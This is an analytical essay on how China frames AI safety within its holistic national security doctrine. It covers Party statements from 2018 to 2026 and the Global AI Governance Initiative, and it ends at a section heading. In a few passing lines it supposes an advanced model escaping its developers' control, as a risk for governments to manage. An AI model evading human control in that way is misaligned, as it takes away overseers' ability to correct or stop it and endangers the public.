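# AI safety within China's holistic national security concept

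## China's holistic national security concept and the meaning of AI safety within it

The holistic national security concept (*zongti guojia anquan guan*) is the Chinese Communist Party's official account of national security. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, introduced it in April 2014. It brings political, military, economic, cultural, technological and many other matters into a single idea of security under Party leadership. The official list of fields now includes artificial intelligence.

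English-speaking researchers mostly use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from accidents, misuse, or a system acting outside human direction when people cannot readily correct or stop it. Chinese officials write about these harms too, but within a doctrine that treats the survival of Party rule as the foundation of all other security. Chinese also uses the same word for safety and security. A foreign government that hopes to agree with Beijing on limits for the most capable AI systems therefore needs to know which kind of security a Chinese text is about.

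### A speech and a law

In November 2013 the Party's Central Committee announced the Central National Security Commission, a new body at the top of the security apparatus. Xi, who heads it, set out his holistic national security concept at its first meeting on 15 April 2014. Zhang (2014), in *Xi outlines new strategy to protect nation*, reported that he warned the members that China had never faced a more complicated situation, at home or abroad. Shen (2014), in *Framing China's National Security*, concluded from the speech that political security was the core and that the leadership would go on seeing domestic factors as the most serious challenge for decades. Many people had expected the commission to deal mainly with foreign threats.

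*A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), the official English text of the main points of Xi's speech, lists eleven fields of security: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. AI is not among them. Xi also asked officials to consider several pairs together, such as internal and external security, or China's own security and the common security of the world. The pair that matters most for AI is development and security.

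The legislature then turned the speech into law on 1 July 2015. Article 2 of the statute, translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), defines national security as a condition in which the regime, sovereignty, unity and territory, the people's welfare, economic and social development and other major state interests face no danger, together with the capacity to maintain that condition. Because the definition includes this capacity, the state can count research laboratories and chip factories as security work.

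Article 4 puts the Party in charge, Article 5 gives policymaking to its central leading body for national security, and Article 11 makes every citizen, company and organisation responsible for safeguarding national security. Article 14 makes 15 April, the date of Xi's speech, an annual day of national security education. *大中小学国家安全教育指导纲要* (2020), a guideline for schools and universities, has primary pupils learn how closely their lives are connected to national security.

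### What comes first

The concept ranks its priorities in three formulas: people's security is the purpose, political security is the foundation, and national interest is the standard. Xi used the first two in 2014. The Party added the third at its October 2017 congress, according to *A Holistic View of National Security*, a bilingual glossary entry on the doctrine.

All three appear in the preface of *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper published in May 2025 by the State Council Information Office, the government's press office. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, called it the first document of its kind for China. *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as the first official policy document on security, defence and geopolitical competition since the defence white paper of July 2019.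 It is the authoritative public statement of the doctrine as a whole.

The word "foundation" can mislead English readers because translators have used it for two different Chinese words, *genben* (root) for political security and *jichu* (base) for economic security. In the English version of Xi's 2014 speech, it describes economic security.

Political security is the foundation of this doctrine, and it shapes policy more than the doctrine's purpose does. In the white paper, the government defines political security as the security of state power and of the political system, and most fundamentally as the Party's leadership and its hold on government. The government also requires officials to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and to cut off the channels through which a non-political risk could become a political one. For any failure of an AI system,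 whether a chatbot or a driverless taxi, a regulator therefore has to ask whether it could become a political problem.

The doctrine makes no provision for a conflict between the people's safety and the Party's hold on power. The government describes the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole" and predicts that every attempt to set them against each other will fail, so nobody can invoke people's security against the Party. Decoding China's *Security*, a 2025 dictionary entry by J. Hellström, concludes that state security should ultimately be understood as security for the Party.

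That seems right about the order of priority, but it can mislead about day-to-day work. The white paper also counts workplace safety (21,800 accidents in 2024, down 11 percent from the previous year), food and drug inspections and disaster relief as national security work, and these protect people from everyday harm. The doctrine covers AI products that injure their users as well as those that unsettle the Party. The order of priority matters when protecting users conflicts with protecting the Party, for instance if publishing the facts of an AI accident would protect users but embarrass the authorities.

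National interest, the third formula, barely changes the order of priorities. The government's list of core interests starts with state power, followed by sovereignty, unity, territory, the people's wellbeing and sustainable development.

### How AI got onto the list

The May 2025 white paper lists twenty fields, up from the eleven that Xi named in 2014. It keeps ten of his fields and lists "cyberspace" instead of "information". The other nine are artificial intelligence, data, biology, finance, food, China's overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. The government says the scope will keep changing as the country develops.

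If "cyberspace" is the old "information" field renamed, nine fields are additions. Six of them already had their own provisions in the 2015 law: finance, food, overseas interests, outer space, the seabed and the polar regions. Only biology, AI and data were new in the decade that followed.

The chapter on security tasks in the 2015 National Security Law does not mention AI. The closest provisions in DigiChina's translation are Article 24, on indigenous and controllable technology, and Article 25, under which the state secures core network technology and punishes hacking and the spread of harmful information online. Article 34 leaves the list of tasks open, so the Party could add fields without amending the law.

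The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the national plan for AI development, linked AI to national security in July 2017. It observed that the major developed countries treated AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and concluded that China also had to plan for AI at the level of national strategy. Here AI is a means to security. By contrast, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), the Data Security Law, placed data security under the holistic concept and gave the main decisions to the central security leadership.

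AI's place on the list of national security fields makes it an area in which the country can suffer harm, while it remains a tool that makes the country stronger. Much of the confusion about Chinese AI policy comes from reading a text about one of these roles as if it were about the other.

### Development and security at once

In 2014, Xi said that development is the foundation of security and security is the precondition of development. Officials call the task "coordinating development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*). The white paper devotes a chapter to it, with the usual comparison to a bird's two wings and a cart's two wheels. Development is the "primary task" and security is the "top priority", and the government does not rank one above the other.

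The Chinese text is blunter than the official English translation in one place. It describes not developing as the *greatest* insecurity, while the translation says only that stagnation leads to insecurity.

In practice, the concept gives officials two duties that can conflict. They should promote new technology, because a poor or backward country cannot protect itself, and they should draw clear security boundaries around it and make sure that nothing crosses them. The government wants to combine regulation of new technologies with industry self-discipline, and to take an active yet prudent approach. Article 13 of the National Security Law also gives officials a personal incentive by making them liable for dereliction of duty in national security work.

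The doctrine does not specify how much growth regulators should give up for how much safety, so the balance can shift with political conditions while the slogan stays the same. Proposing to halt AI development permanently would conflict with the doctrine, as would ignoring the risks. A temporary or narrow limit, which officials could present as a safety line that allows development to continue, fits the doctrine much better.

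### AI and "overstretching" in the white paper of 2025

*China's National Security in the New Era* discusses AI several times, presenting it differently each time. The opening survey of world affairs groups AI with quantum technology and biotechnology as double-edged technologies. The government writes that they bring unpredictable risks, affect national security and social stability everywhere, and may even reshape the international security landscape.

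The chapter on modernisation presents AI as a technology to master. The government reports forward-looking programmes in AI and quantum information, alongside a national effort on high-end chips and industrial software to master what the Chinese text calls "stranglehold" technologies, which foreigners can withhold. Later in the chapter, the government concedes that governance has fallen behind the technology, and reports that China has set up a regulatory and assessment system for AI safety and security that covers personnel, technology, infrastructure and management. Elsewhere it promises faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving.

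The chapter on foreign policy treats AI as a subject of diplomacy. China wants an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, opposes "erecting walls", and points to its Global AI Governance Initiative and to a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

The paper does not name any frontier risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable systems: help with weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks, or loss of human control. The closest it comes is the phrase "unpredictable risks and challenges." Not much should be read into this omission, because a paper on twenty fields of security is a poor place to look for technical detail. The Party's decisions on AI and the technical standards are better sources. Still, the doctrine's main public statement neither commits China to act on frontier risk nor prevents it from doing so.

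The government is far more specific about American restrictions. It opposes "overstretching" national security (*anquan fanhua*), Beijing's term for using security claims to justify trade and technology barriers. It writes that certain countries have waged tariff, trade, technology and information wars on China in the name of security. It rejects the abuse of export controls, unilateral sanctions and the application of one country's laws abroad.

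A government that lists twenty fields of security, and keeps the list open, is in an awkward position to accuse others of stretching the idea. The white paper seems to anticipate this objection. It says that China's broad notion of security serves the country's survival and sustainable development, and that it aims at neither "over-securitization" nor absolute security. It defends China's export control law, its reviews of foreign investment and data, and its revised counter-espionage law as measures aimed solely at conduct that harms legitimate Chinese interests.

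This answer does not settle much, because any government that restricts exports would say the same of its own rules, and the paper offers no test that an outsider could apply to both. The complaint does show that the restrictions are a priority for China. The Chinese government names four red lines in relations with the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. Since technology restrictions affect the right to development, Chinese negotiators have grounds in doctrine to bring up chips in a conversation about AI safety, even if the other side would rather discuss the two separately.

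### One word for safety and security

In English, the difference between safety and security is roughly whether somebody intends harm. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at a power plant, and nuclear security means stopping thieves and saboteurs. Chinese uses *anquan* for both. The official translation of the white paper renders *he anquan*, literally "nuclear *anquan*", as "nuclear safety and security", and *shengwu anquan* as "biosafety and biosecurity", since the Chinese phrase covers both a laboratory leak and the deliberate release of a pathogen.

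They treated AI the same way, translating a heading that uses *anquan* once, after the words for networks, data and artificial intelligence, as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". An English reader would take "AI safety" alone to mean that a system behaves as its makers intend, and "AI security" to mean protecting a model from hackers who would steal or corrupt it, or a state defending itself against what others do with AI. The Chinese heading allows all of these readings.

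The choice of translation also affects how the doctrine's first principle reads in English. *Renmin anquan* is "the people's security" in the English text of Xi's speech, "the safety of the people" in the white paper and "personal security" in the glossary entry *A Holistic View of National Security*. The last version suggests a claim that each individual could make, but *renmin* means the people as a body.

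The word *guojia* is also ambiguous. *Guojia anquan* can mean national security or state security, and Decoding China treats the two English terms as interchangeable. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a body of the US Congress and administration, uses "state security" in its listing of the 2015 statute, *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). An older State Security Law had been in force from 1993 until November 2014, when the legislature repealed it through a new counter-espionage law. The older law dealt with counter-espionage, while the 2015 statute also covers grain reserves and the seabed.

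Chinese discussion of AI safety is not always about regime security, nor does the term always mean what a researcher in London or San Francisco means by it. The word alone does not settle which meaning applies, but the harm a text describes and the remedy it prescribes usually do. A rule that requires tests for dangerous capabilities addresses a different problem from one that requires tests for forbidden political content, even if both have *anquan* in the title.

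### Securitization, and how well the idea travels

In international relations, the theory of securitization explains what happens when someone labels a subject a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed it in the 1990s. They treat security as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. A speaker, usually a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, called the referent object. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

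Suppose a minister declares that foreign AI models could bring down the political order, so agencies must have the power to block them overnight. The minister is the speaker, the models are the threat, the political order is the referent object, and the overnight ban is the exceptional measure. Whether the securitization succeeds depends on the audience. The term "securitization" applies whether or not the danger is real.

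Nyman (2023), in *Towards a global security studies*, objects that this theory grew out of European and American politics and presents a local idea of security as universal. Its founders based their understanding of security on the traditional idea of national security, in which a state protects itself from outside, mostly military, threats. Nyman examined 140 Chinese texts from 1926 to 2022, chiefly leaders' speeches, policy documents and laws. She found a hybrid concept that combines Soviet institutional models, European and American vocabulary, and Chinese ideas. Two lasting differences from the Western concept are that the referent object is the party-state rather than simply the state, and that threats do not come primarily from outside.

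Her finding fits the white paper and Shen's early reading of Xi's speech. It also points to problems with two other parts of the theory, starting with the audience. Chinese leaders do not need a parliamentary majority or an election win to act on a security claim, so it is less clear whom they have to persuade. Their audience still includes the officials who must carry out the policy, the companies and schools that must go along with it, and foreigners. A section heading in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* describes the 2025 document as promoting Party concepts of security for the world, and the government lists presenting its doctrine abroad among its tasks.

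The exception is harder to apply to China because the theory assumes a line between normal politics and emergency. Chinese law makes security a permanent duty in every field and grants standing powers to match, so officials rarely need to break rules in the name of security. Article 59 of the National Security Law, for example, provides for routine security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and online products.

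The theory can still be used to ask the more modest question of what changes once a problem is labelled a security issue. The label may bring in a different agency, allow the use of an investigative power, or move the problem up the leadership's agenda. Nyman's working definition of security, as a political discourse that legitimates the exercise of state power, does not require an emergency.

Two states can securitize AI mutually or in parallel. In mutual securitization, each state treats AI as a security matter because of the other and cites the other's measures to justify its own. In parallel securitization, each state treats AI as a security matter for its own reasons. A useful test is whether a measure would still have a purpose without the rival state. It belongs to a parallel process if officials would keep it anyway, and to a mutual one if it would lose its purpose.

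The Chinese texts contain evidence both that China is reacting to other countries and that it has separate security concerns of its own. The 2017 plan justified a national AI strategy partly by what the developed countries were doing, and the drive against "stranglehold" technologies assumes that foreigners might withhold them. The Party's concern for its own rule, however, would remain even if Washington changed its policy. The difference matters for diplomacy because two governments that are reacting to each other can wind the process down step by step through reciprocal concessions. When their concerns are separate, concessions by one side do little, though the two may still cooperate where those concerns overlap.

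### Who does what

Several Chinese bodies treat AI as a security matter. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It is also a Party organ. The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020) list the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as two names for one body.

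TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes technical standards under the CAC's guidance, but security officials and regulators lead it. According to Hong Yanqing's lecture slides on data law, *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (2023), its chair came from that same Party office and its vice-chairs from the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry, the cryptography administration and a security testing centre. The committee had 100 members at the time, and more than 650 organisations took part in its work.

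The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service. Under Articles 42 and 52 of the National Security Law, state security organs collect intelligence and can investigate, detain and arrest people. According to Decoding China, the ministry also spies on dissidents in China who have foreign connections, and on Uyghurs, Tibetans and democracy activists abroad. The Foreign Ministry negotiates with other governments and presents China's AI proposals to them. It is the body most likely to talk about humanity's security, while the Ministry of State Security is the most likely to talk about hostile forces. Neither ministry speaks for the whole system, which answers to the Party centre.

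### Four questions

The doctrine, the double meaning of *anquan* and the theory's categories lead to four questions to ask about any Chinese or American statement or measure on AI.

1. Whose security does it protect? The candidates include the Party, the nation, the users of a product and humanity, and a single text may name several of them. It then matters which one the measures actually serve.
2. Against what? A model that escapes human control, a foreign intelligence service, a rumour that spreads online and a ban on chip exports are very different threats, although Chinese officials can file all of them under *anquan*.
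3. By which measures? A speech costs little. A licence requirement, a mandatory test or a criminal investigation shows that officials are prepared to pay a price, and the choice of agency shows what sort of problem they think they have.
4. What would it let China agree with others? Two governments can exchange warnings about dangerous systems without sharing an ideology. They can hardly do so if one of them regards the exchange itself as a risk to its rule, or expects the other to use it to preserve a technological lead.

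## Communist Party statements that made AI a security matter, 2018–2026

Party leaders' public statements on AI risk have mostly been single clauses. The leaders meet in private, and the state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary, called a readout. Officials and foreign analysts compare its wording with earlier texts and note where each clause appears, because a promise in a chapter on national security concerns different agencies from the same promise in a chapter on culture.

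### The first phrases, 2018 to 2023

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party, held a study session on the state of AI. At these sessions an outside expert lectures and the general secretary gives a speech. The lecturer that day was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, according to whom the leadership also uses study sessions to build consensus and send signals to lower officials.

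Xi told the Politburo to prevent potential risks, safeguard the people's interests and national security, and "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". This instruction appears near the end of the readout, in a passage on using AI for public services and social governance, shortly after remarks on smart cities and public security. Xi did not name the risks, but to address them he called for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for accompanying rules.

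Most of the speech was about catching up with other countries. Xi wanted China to have the core technologies of AI "firmly grasped in our own hands", so "controllable" meant something rather different from what an AI safety researcher would expect. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) concluded that leaders who used the phrase in those years were thinking much more about national security and sovereign control over AI than about whether the systems themselves were safe. That seems right for the 2018 speech.

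The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned the Party's attention to general-purpose AI. On 28 April 2023 Xinhua published the readout of the Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy. In the English wording of SCMP's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, the leaders resolved to "pay attention to the development of AGI" and to "take risk prevention into account". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to handle a very wide range of tasks, although the Chinese term can also refer to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The leaders treated risk as secondary, a condition on a plan for growth. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide treats the readout as a shift in policy because earlier government plans had rarely mentioned general systems.

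On 30 May 2023, the National Security Commission told officials to protect political security and to improve the "security governance" of AI and of data on the internet, as quoted in AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023). According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the commission also told officials to prepare for "stormy seas" and to monitor security risks in real time.

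The commission put AI in the same sentence as political security, the security of Party rule. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, found that official security discourse early in Xi's third term still centred on regime security, prevention, and the links between internal and external threats. The clause on AI fits that pattern. So within five weeks the leadership had presented AI both as an industry to develop with some care and as a possible danger to Party rule. Neither text mentioned a system escaping human control.

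### The Third Plenum sentence of July 2024

The Central Committee is the larger body of senior officials from which the Politburo is drawn. Its third full meeting, or plenum, in each five-year term usually sets economic and social policy. The current committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024, and Xinhua (2024) reported that the full text of the plenum's Decision came out on 21 July.

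In the official English version of the Decision, the Central Committee promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Both translations chose "safety" for *anquan*, which can also mean "security". The sentence's position in the Decision is a better guide to its meaning.

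The AI clause is the last one in item 51, in Part XIII, on national security. Item 51 covers "public security" in the sense of protecting the public from harm: disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. The Central Committee did not mention AI in item 50, on the national security system, or in item 53, on foreign sanctions and interference. Generative AI has a separate clause in Part X, on culture, in an item on governing cyberspace that also covers the management of online public opinion.

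Sheehan concludes from this layout that the safety clause refers to large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and not to the content that chatbots produce. The text supports him well on content, but it is less clear about what the clause does cover. The same sentence promises to strengthen cybersecurity, so the clause could equally refer to hackers who tamper with a model or to a model that nobody can stop. The opening of Part XIII also applies the holistic approach to national security to the rest of the part, and political security remains the foundation of that approach.

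### How a phrase becomes policy

A promise in a Party decision has no legal force of its own. To turn its promises into action, the Central Committee called in the closing items of the Decision for leaders to set tasks and timelines, assign a competent department to each reform, define that department's responsibilities, and inspect the results. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* reports 300 reform measures with a 2029 deadline.

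The department first needs to know what the phrase means, which official study guides help explain. For the Third Plenum, publishers under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments compiled a question-and-answer book, parts of which appear in CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. A typical entry quotes a phrase from the Decision, explains why it matters and lists what to do. The entry on the social credit system, for instance, gives four reasons and five sets of measures, beginning with speeding up legislation.

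After that, a ministry can issue a plan or a technical committee can write a standard. If the matter needs a statute, then under the Decision's formula Party committees lead, the people's congresses play the principal role and government departments provide support. Standards usually come first because they don't have to go through the legislature.

Official commentaries on the AI sentence soon followed, but they emphasized different risks. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) quotes a study guide for Party cadres, reportedly edited by Xi, that told them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The guide also described AI as deciding "the fate of all mankind" and called for regulation that acts before harm occurs. An official explainer that Sheehan examined covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention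 the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to those risks, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

Scholars then added detail to the design. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences presented oversight as a necessary response to AI risk and as a first step that would remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth. They wanted government to lead, with markets and communities contributing.

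In September 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first technical product, its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. It divides responsibility for safety among developers, service providers and users. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) linked the framework to the Plenum, suggesting that it might supply some of the detail missing from the Decision. The link is plausible, but the framework appeared less than two months after the Decision, and a committee of that size had probably started drafting before July. The Plenum sentence may have given the work more authority without having prompted it.

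Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that, by early 2025, plans for technical standards covered frontier risks and leading Chinese institutions had launched a China AI Safety & Development Association at the French AI Action Summit. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up to test advanced models. In August 2024, Sheehan had named such an institution as a strong sign to watch for, but warned that several parts of the Chinese state were competing for leadership on AI. An association of existing institutions avoids that competition but lacks a regulator's powers. AI also appeared in the 2025 national emergency plan and in the Cybersecurity Law as amended that October.

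Phrases also move up the hierarchy. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Two years later nearly the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced himself. When top leaders use a phrase, they may therefore be endorsing work that scientists and ministries have been doing for years, which makes it hard to treat any Party statement as the start of policy. Their endorsement lets the officials already doing that work cite the Central Committee when another ministry objects.

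### The statements of 2025 and 2026

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the Chinese readout, the topic was strengthening both the development and the regulation of AI. The topic in 2018 had been only the state of the technology and its trends. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. Xi admitted to gaps in basic theory and core technology, and told his colleagues to focus on high-end chips and basic software. The headline was about self-reliance and practical applications.

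Xi's remarks on risk were more specific than any before them. He described both the risks and the opportunities of AI as unprecedented. He called for faster work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines, and for a system of "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". He also repeated the 2018 formula that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. ChinaTalk judged these remarks more forward-leaning than those of 2018, and possibly than any earlier statement from Xi. It also noted that they resembled documents the new safety association had handed out in Paris two months earlier.

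Chinese officials already used this vocabulary for other dangers. In the Third Plenum Decision, the Central Committee asked for monitoring and early warning against disease and biological hazards, and for emergency response in public health. By applying the same words to AI, Xi treated it as a source of accidents that can spread, which officials should detect early and contain. That is a substantial change from 2018, but the readout did not require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

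The government's white paper on national security, published in May 2025, listed AI among its security fields. In October the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). In the passage on digital development, the Committee promoted the use of AI across the economy and promised stronger governance, repeating Xi's April list of laws, policies, standards and ethical guidelines. In the part on national security, it included AI among the newer fields, such as data, biology and outer space, in which the state should build up its security capacity.

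The legislature approved the full plan in March 2026. The "Digital China" part of the plan's outline begins with the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, then covers the use of digital and intelligent technology in every field, and ends with a chapter on a "healthy and orderly" environment for development. Xi had used the same adjectives for AI in April 2025. In this arrangement, rules are a condition for the industry's continued growth.

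Xi spoke about AI governance again in Shanghai in July 2026, this time to a foreign audience. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, summarized Xi's policy for a domestic audience. He described innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

### How seriously to take the phrases

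Some observers conclude from this record that the leadership has come to take severe AI risk seriously. They can point to how the Party's statements developed, from an unexplained slogan in 2018 to placing AI alongside epidemics and disasters in 2024, and then to a warning and response system in 2025. Some of the language, such as the study guide's warning about the fate of mankind, would also be unnecessary in propaganda for AI adoption. Concordia AI reported that at Davos in January 2025, one of China's seven highest officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI.

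Some of the government's advisers have also warned that AI could be catastrophic. Sheehan notes that senior scientists influence Chinese AI policy more than company executives do, roughly the reverse of the American situation. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, co-authored a 2023 paper that named human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI. Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, was another co-author. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-authored a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves beyond human abilities, and called a catastrophe inevitable without countermeasures.

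This shows that the leadership had access to the warnings, but not that it believed them. Gao gave his lecture three years before that paper, and in July 2024 he was still describing AGI as a distant possibility. Party researchers do explore extreme scenarios. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, starts from a "Chernobyl accident" in AI and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. His article shows that researchers at the Party's own academy may discuss the subject, but a doctoral student does not speak for the Politburo.

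Sceptics say the Party's wording on AI safety has changed little, and its aim of catching up with the United States has not changed at all. "Safe, reliable and controllable" appeared in 2018 and again in 2025, both times in speeches that were mostly about advancing China's technology. Sheehan, who takes the shift in Chinese views seriously, also thinks the leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind as about safety. Their advisers often cite the Party saying, repeated in the white paper, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. One reading of the April 2025 session in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* was that adoption comes first.

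Institutions that put the phrases into practice often describe the relationship between safety and development in the same way. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published a safety report in January 2026, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The institute describes a "safety core" embedded in a "development flywheel" and argues that industry cannot achieve high-quality, sustainable growth without that core. Zhang and Li similarly argue that oversight would release growth.

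The sceptics are right that AI safety ranks below economic development, but so does food safety, and Chinese officials still close factories over it. A baseline requirement can bind if somebody defines the baseline and accepts the economic losses from enforcing it. The Party's statements do not meet these conditions for the most capable AI systems. They do not identify a capability that should stop a training run or delay a release, or name an official with the power to order either. The closest they come is the study guide's instruction to give up growth that sacrifices safety, which does not specify how much safety or how much growth.

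The evidence suggests that the leadership's attention to AI accidents rose sharply between 2018 and 2025, while its ranking of goals did not change. It is still unclear what the leadership means by unprecedented risk. The Plenum sentence would cover a loss of control over an advanced system, a failure in a power grid or a large cyberattack, and the Party has not published a ranking of these dangers.

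This suggests that other governments could most easily agree with China to exchange warnings about dangerous incidents or to settle whom to call in an emergency. Such agreements would extend measures Xi has already ordered within China, and they would not slow Chinese development. A shared limit on model capability would need authority that no Party statement up to September 2026 had provided.

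## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the organisation built on it

On 18 October 2023 Xi told a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, that China would launch a Global AI Governance Initiative. China's later AI proposals have built on it. China wrote the initiative for foreign governments, so it shows how Beijing presents abroad a doctrine that ranks Party rule first at home.

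The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the Initiative as part of an effort to advance three older initiatives, on development, security and civilization (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General and asked the UN to circulate it under five agenda items (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). One of these is the convention that bans biological weapons, which the Initiative never mentions.

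### The text of October 2023

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, consists of three opening paragraphs and eleven proposals. Ten begin with "We should" and one with "We must". The initiative sets no deadlines, defines no thresholds and does not propose anyone to check whether countries comply.

China opens the Initiative by calling AI governance a common task that "bears on the future of humanity". It asks all countries to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", and to put equal emphasis on development and security, as Chinese officials must at home. It also wants AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Xi had used the first three adjectives in his 2018 speech to the Politburo. China added "equitable" for foreign readers, above all those in countries with little AI of their own.

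The proposals cover four subjects.

| Subject | What China proposes |
|---|---|
| Risks from AI systems and their misuse | Testing based on risk levels; systems that people can review, monitor and trace; AI always under human control; joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups; prudence in military use; AI tools to prevent AI risks |
| Sovereignty and political content | Suppliers obey the laws of the countries they serve; no use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' social systems; respect for differences in national policy |
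| Access to technology | Equal rights to develop AI; no ideological lines, exclusive groups, technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures"; open-source release; help for developing countries |
| General good practice | Privacy, non-discrimination, ethical review |

The clauses on risk could support cooperation on the most capable systems, such as an agreement to test models before release or to share methods for keeping them controllable. But China did not specify what the tests should look for or what should happen to a model that fails. "Human control" could apply to a military drone, a chatbot or a system more intelligent than its makers. Traceability could also help a regulator find the person who requested an output.

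The sovereignty clauses reflect China's domestic priorities, although the text is framed around humanity. China opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", and in China that order includes Party rule. A covert influence campaign by a foreign state would breach this clause, but Beijing could also apply it to a foreign chatbot that gave Chinese users a frank account of their leaders. Elsewhere, China makes "ensuring social security" a premise of AI development. Here the phrase means the security of society, one of the fields Xi listed in 2014, rather than welfare provision such as pensions.

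China does not name the United States in the Initiative, but the clause against disrupting the AI supply chain is obviously aimed at American export controls. If Washington lifted those controls, that clause would lose its purpose, but China would still want the clauses on sovereignty and human control. The Initiative therefore contains both mutual and parallel securitization.

China's call for open source makes no exception for dangerous models, so it fits poorly with the call to stop terrorists from misusing AI. The conflict hardly matters for a weak model, but it matters a great deal for one that could help someone make a pathogen, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

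### Common security as a diplomatic offer

Much of the AI Initiative's wording comes from the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles for relations between states that Xi proposed in April 2022. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which the Chinese central government published the following February, lists AI fifteenth among twenty priorities for cooperation, between biosecurity and outer space. In it, China offered to promote "an international mechanism with broad participation" and governance frameworks, standards and norms "based on extensive consensus". Eight months later, the AI Initiative repeated the language on frameworks and norms almost word for word and changed the mechanism to an international institution that countries would discuss at the UN.

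The four adjectives for security come from the same source. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a 2024 book on how China speaks about global dangers, shows that they are the "conceptual guidance" of the Global Security Initiative, while respect for sovereignty is its "basic premise". "Common" is the most important of them for diplomacy. Vuori quotes a 2017 speech at the UN in which Xi said that no country can have security while others are in turmoil, and that none can enjoy absolute security.

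In effect, China is offering to help with dangers that threaten everyone, on the condition that no state seeks its own safety at China's expense. The offer of help suits frontier risk fairly well. A model that escaped its developers' control in California could do damage in Shanghai, so neither country can make itself safe alone. The condition gives China grounds to object to any American attempt to gain safety by holding Chinese laboratories back.

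Governments can also easily interpret the principle to suit their own interests. Vuori points out that Chinese commentators on the Global Security Initiative defend the "indivisibility of security", a Russian notion, while Beijing avoids directly condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A government that wants to use common security as a standard for AI would have to ask who decides when one state's safety measures harm another.

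In the concept paper, China supported a complete prohibition on weapons of mass destruction and offered to help countries strengthen their export controls against proliferation. It therefore accepts that some technology is too dangerous to circulate freely, but it did not apply this reasoning to AI models.

### Whether humanity is the referent object

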